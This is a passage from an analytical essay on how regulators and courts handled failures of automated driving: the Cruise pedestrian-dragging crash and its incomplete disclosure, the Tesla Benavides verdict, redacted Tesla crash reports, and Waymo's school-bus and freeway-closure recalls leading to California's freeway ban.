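Two further requirements would be easy to add. First, the maker should state the injury rates it expects for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers separately, so that nobody can later use a better average to hide a rise in one group. Second, the maker and the authority should agree in advance on the results that would trigger a pause, such as a certain number of injuries within the first million miles. If they wait until a child has been hurt, the company will have a strong incentive to argue that the crash was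 unusual, and officials will be under pressure to act before they know what happened.

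## What happened when the oversight was tested?

American regulators and courts have already faced several serious failures of automated driving. Some killed or badly injured people. In others, Waymo's cars broke the rules around schoolchildren and road workers without hitting anyone, and officials had to decide whether to act before somebody got hurt.

### Cruise and the woman under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph before stopping with her underneath. Firefighters freed her, and she survived with severe injuries. The human driver fled.

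The second movement was meant as a safety measure. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over to clear the lane, depending on the type of impact. The front of the car had hit the woman, but the software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over. One camera still had her legs in view, but the software was no longer tracking her as a person. Engineers Cruise hired to study the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and checked before driving on.

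Cruise staff met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless permits, said the video it saw ended at the first stop. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. In January 2024, lawyers the company had hired reported that staff had planned to play the video without describing it, but that a bad internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive anyone.

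A bad connection can't explain the written reports. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later and recalled 950 of them to change how they behaved after a collision. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a person in the car.

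Cruise later paid fines of $112,500 to the state commission that regulates paid rides and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. A company of that size could treat such fines as a minor expense, but it needed a permit to run a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

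The car's data recorder captured what happened, but the DMV depended on Cruise to show it the recording. If the permit had required Cruise to hand over the complete file within a day of any injury, nobody would have had to argue about what Cruise had shown on a video call.

### The Benavides verdict

Courts have more power than most regulators to make a company produce its data, but the process can take years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

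Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. For years the company said it could not find crucial data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the impact. Tesla conceded that it had handled the data clumsily but denied hiding it. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had stayed on where it was not meant to be used and had given McGee no urgent warning before the road ended.

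In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said the driver alone had caused the crash and that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but an appeal court could still reduce the award or throw it out.

Tesla can reasonably argue that McGee caused the crash, because he was legally the driver, had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator. But the jury decided that a company can share the blame if it sells a system that encourages such inattention and works on roads it was not designed for. The trial has already made the data public, whatever the appeal court decides.

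As a form of oversight, though, the case was slow. More than six years passed between the crash and the verdict, and Tesla sold millions of cars in that time. The plaintiffs also needed the money and patience to have an expert take apart a computer, and they had to refuse to settle.

### What Tesla blacks out

Without a lawsuit, the public mostly relies on the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two reports that are hard to learn anything from. On 6 October 2025, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway at about 9:25 pm. A lorry knocked it into a second lorry, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. On 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 am. A pickup truck hit it from behind and killed its driver.

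Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged in both cars and that both were at 0 mph. The public knows this much only because the news site Electrek matched the reports to the two crashes. Tesla blacked out three other parts of each report as confidential business information:

- The description of the crash would help to explain why the car stopped. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there. Tesla's system can also bring a car to a halt when its driver stops responding, so the driver may have been asleep or ill. These explanations call for very different remedies.
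- The software version would show whether the two cars were running the same program, and whether Tesla has replaced it since.
- The operating-area field would show whether the driver was using the system on the kind of road it was designed for, which was a central dispute in the Benavides case.

A company can have good reasons to keep some of this private, since a detailed description might show rivals how its software works. That reason is weak for the software version, which any Tesla owner can look up on the car's screen. Waymo publishes descriptions of its crashes and still leads the American market, so a company can disclose them without ruining its business.

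NHTSA receives Tesla's reports without the redactions, but outsiders don't, so they can't judge whether the regulator is doing enough. If the same fault made two cars stop in live traffic lanes within a month, a researcher who could see the full reports might notice the pattern and press for a recall.

Popa writes that the Dutch vehicle authority also kept safety information secret. It approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at the company's request. People who share the road with these cars can't see the review, though other European governments considering whether to accept the system may be able to. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more American deaths in which the company's driver assistance was engaged, and found the same problem with redacted federal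 records.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving off too early after stopping for these buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on, because the software wrongly put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped.

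Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a school bus's stop arm. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

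The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known case. That is quick for a vehicle recall, which can take many months when owners have to bring in their cars for a new part, but the violations continued.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more illegal passes in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have received the update yet. Waymo said its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. The district still asked the company to stay away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to a district official in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to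 Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

The district knew its streets and its timetable, but it had no power to make Waymo stop. NHTSA could have sought a wider recall, and Texas did not yet have its current licensing rules. Under the district's request, Waymo would have lost a few hours of service around some schools each day, a small precaution while engineers found out whether the fix worked.

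### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the Austin violations involved a person as well as the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that met an oncoming school bus at about 7:55 am on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

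Remote assistance is supposed to be good at this sort of problem. The car was standing still, the worker did not have to answer within a second, and the question had a plain yes-or-no answer. The NTSB has not explained the mistake. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus, been in the habit of clearing cars quickly, or been misled by other traffic. Four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it.

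Those five drivers make Waymo's comparison with humans easier to believe, but they don't excuse the software, which was uncertain enough to request help and then drove on because of one wrong answer. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that sends a car past a possible school bus. The car would wait a little longer, but two people would have to make the same mistake to send it past a school bus wrongly.

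### Did the school bus fix work?

The NTSB soon began investigating another case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, had already written in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully solved the problem.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's update was an adequate fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. That doesn't show the update was useless, because the period after it was several times longer than the period before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in the eight weeks before the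 update and 30 in the next 30 school weeks. Most of the incidents would have happened after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.

Although Waymo is much more open than Tesla about its crashes, the public can't do that calculation with the real numbers. NHTSA's filing marks the most important figure, the total count, as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI failures.

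Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have worked where the first one did not. But that period includes the summer holidays, and police issue a citation only when somebody reports the violation and can prove it. NHTSA's inquiry opened almost a year after the update, so for most of a school year no authority had established whether the remedy worked.

### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

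Waymo's freeway failures followed a similar course in 2026, except that a regulator eventually stopped the cars. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, made some changes and lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an area where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

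In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, Waymo gives two causes. Sometimes a car failed to recognise the construction zone. At other times it gave avoiding another freeway hazard too much priority over staying out of the closed lane. The school bus failures also came partly from how the software ranked dangers. Because the cars shared the same software, seven of them made the same mistake on one day.

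The new software was better at recognising work zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. All the affected cars had it by 29 June. Waymo said in its filing that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, whereas Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. Both dates may be right if the cars first returned to freeways without passengers.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car slows all traffic so that crews can deal with something ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

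The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones despite corrections made after May. The public learned of the order on 17 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo then confirmed it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance".

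Waymo says the California incidents were largely isolated and caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The company is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It must show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can resume freeway rides. The DMV has set no date for this.

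### Does a halt before any injury show that oversight works?

There is a good case that the oversight works. The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, compared with 22 days for Cruise, and it did so without waiting for an injury. If regulators had to wait until a car hit a road worker, that worker would in effect have been part of the test. The DMV's order was also proportionate, because it removed the cars from the roads where they were failing and left the rest of the service running.

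The absence of injuries is weak evidence that the danger was small. Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes at least 16 times, counting Phoenix, the Bay Area in May and Burlingame. If each entry carried the same independent chance of injuring somebody, 16 entries without an injury would still be compatible with a chance of about one in six. The evidence is weaker than that, because several cars entered the same closure together, so their entries were not independent.

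No one has shown that Waymo's cars crash far less often on freeways than human drivers do. If they do, that would be a strong objection to the ban, which could cause more injuries than it prevents as passengers go back to human drivers. But Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the company had no equivalent freeway record to answer the DMV's concern. Publishing one would help its case more than repeating its figures from city streets.

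The DMV could also have issued a narrower order, such as a ban only at night or on routes with scheduled roadworks. That would have dealt with many planned closures, but not with the traffic break on Interstate 280, which nobody could have predicted from a schedule.

A more serious criticism of the summer is that nobody appears to have published an independent test of Waymo's second fix before the cars went back. Waymo had paused, changed its software and returned twice before the cars failed again in November. It could have demonstrated the fix to officials by sending cars with a person at the wheel towards real closures, on different nights and with different layouts of cones and signs. Such a test would not have covered everything, but it might have shown that the cars still couldn't be relied on to stay out.

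California's order applies only within the state. Passengers and road crews in Arizona, Texas and Florida benefited because Waymo chose to pause there too. Cruise made the same choice in 2023. A company with less to lose might have kept operating in every state that had not ordered it to stop.

### Which failures could approval have caught?

A tougher approval process would have caught some of these problems but not others:

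| Failure | What a check before approval could have found | What only experience in service could show |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath | The wrong response, using a dummy on a test track | How rarely such a crash occurs |
| Waymo's cars left school buses too early | Nothing at first approval, because a later update caused it | The first cases, and whether the fix worked |
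| A remote worker gave the wrong answer | Weak training or unclear camera views | How often workers make mistakes on a normal shift |
| Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes | Failures with common layouts of signs and cones | Failures with unusual combinations of hazards |
| Autopilot worked on an unsuitable road | The lack of a limit on where drivers could use it | How many drivers used it there |

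Cruise's failure would have been the easiest to find. An assessor could have asked what the car does when somebody is trapped beneath it, and then staged the situation. Less than two months before the crash, California had allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The Autopilot problem was known by 2017, when the NTSB, after a fatal crash in Florida, recommended that carmakers stop drivers from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for. In Europe an authority could have made that a condition of approval, but the NTSB can only make recommendations.

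The school bus failure shows why approving a car once isn't enough. The cars had the feature that avoids blocking buses before August 2025, and it caused no known trouble until Waymo changed a different part of the software. A short set of fixed tests for every major release might have caught this if the test bus stood still for at least a minute. The faulty version would often have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped.

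Testing a car cannot show whether its maker will be honest after a crash. The maker's honesty depends on the penalties for a false report and, more reliably, on whether investigators can get the data without relying on the company to present it.

Monitoring worked unevenly. NHTSA opened an investigation because of news coverage, 25 days after Waymo found its first school bus violation. The federal reporting rule covers only crashes, so it did not apply to the school bus violations or freeway incursions, none of which was a crash. If companies had been required to report serious traffic violations as well, NHTSA could have compared violation rates before and after each update within weeks.

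For now, regulators learn of many such failures because a camera happens to record them. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record every vehicle passing the stop arm, and a passing driver filmed the Waymo on Interstate 280.
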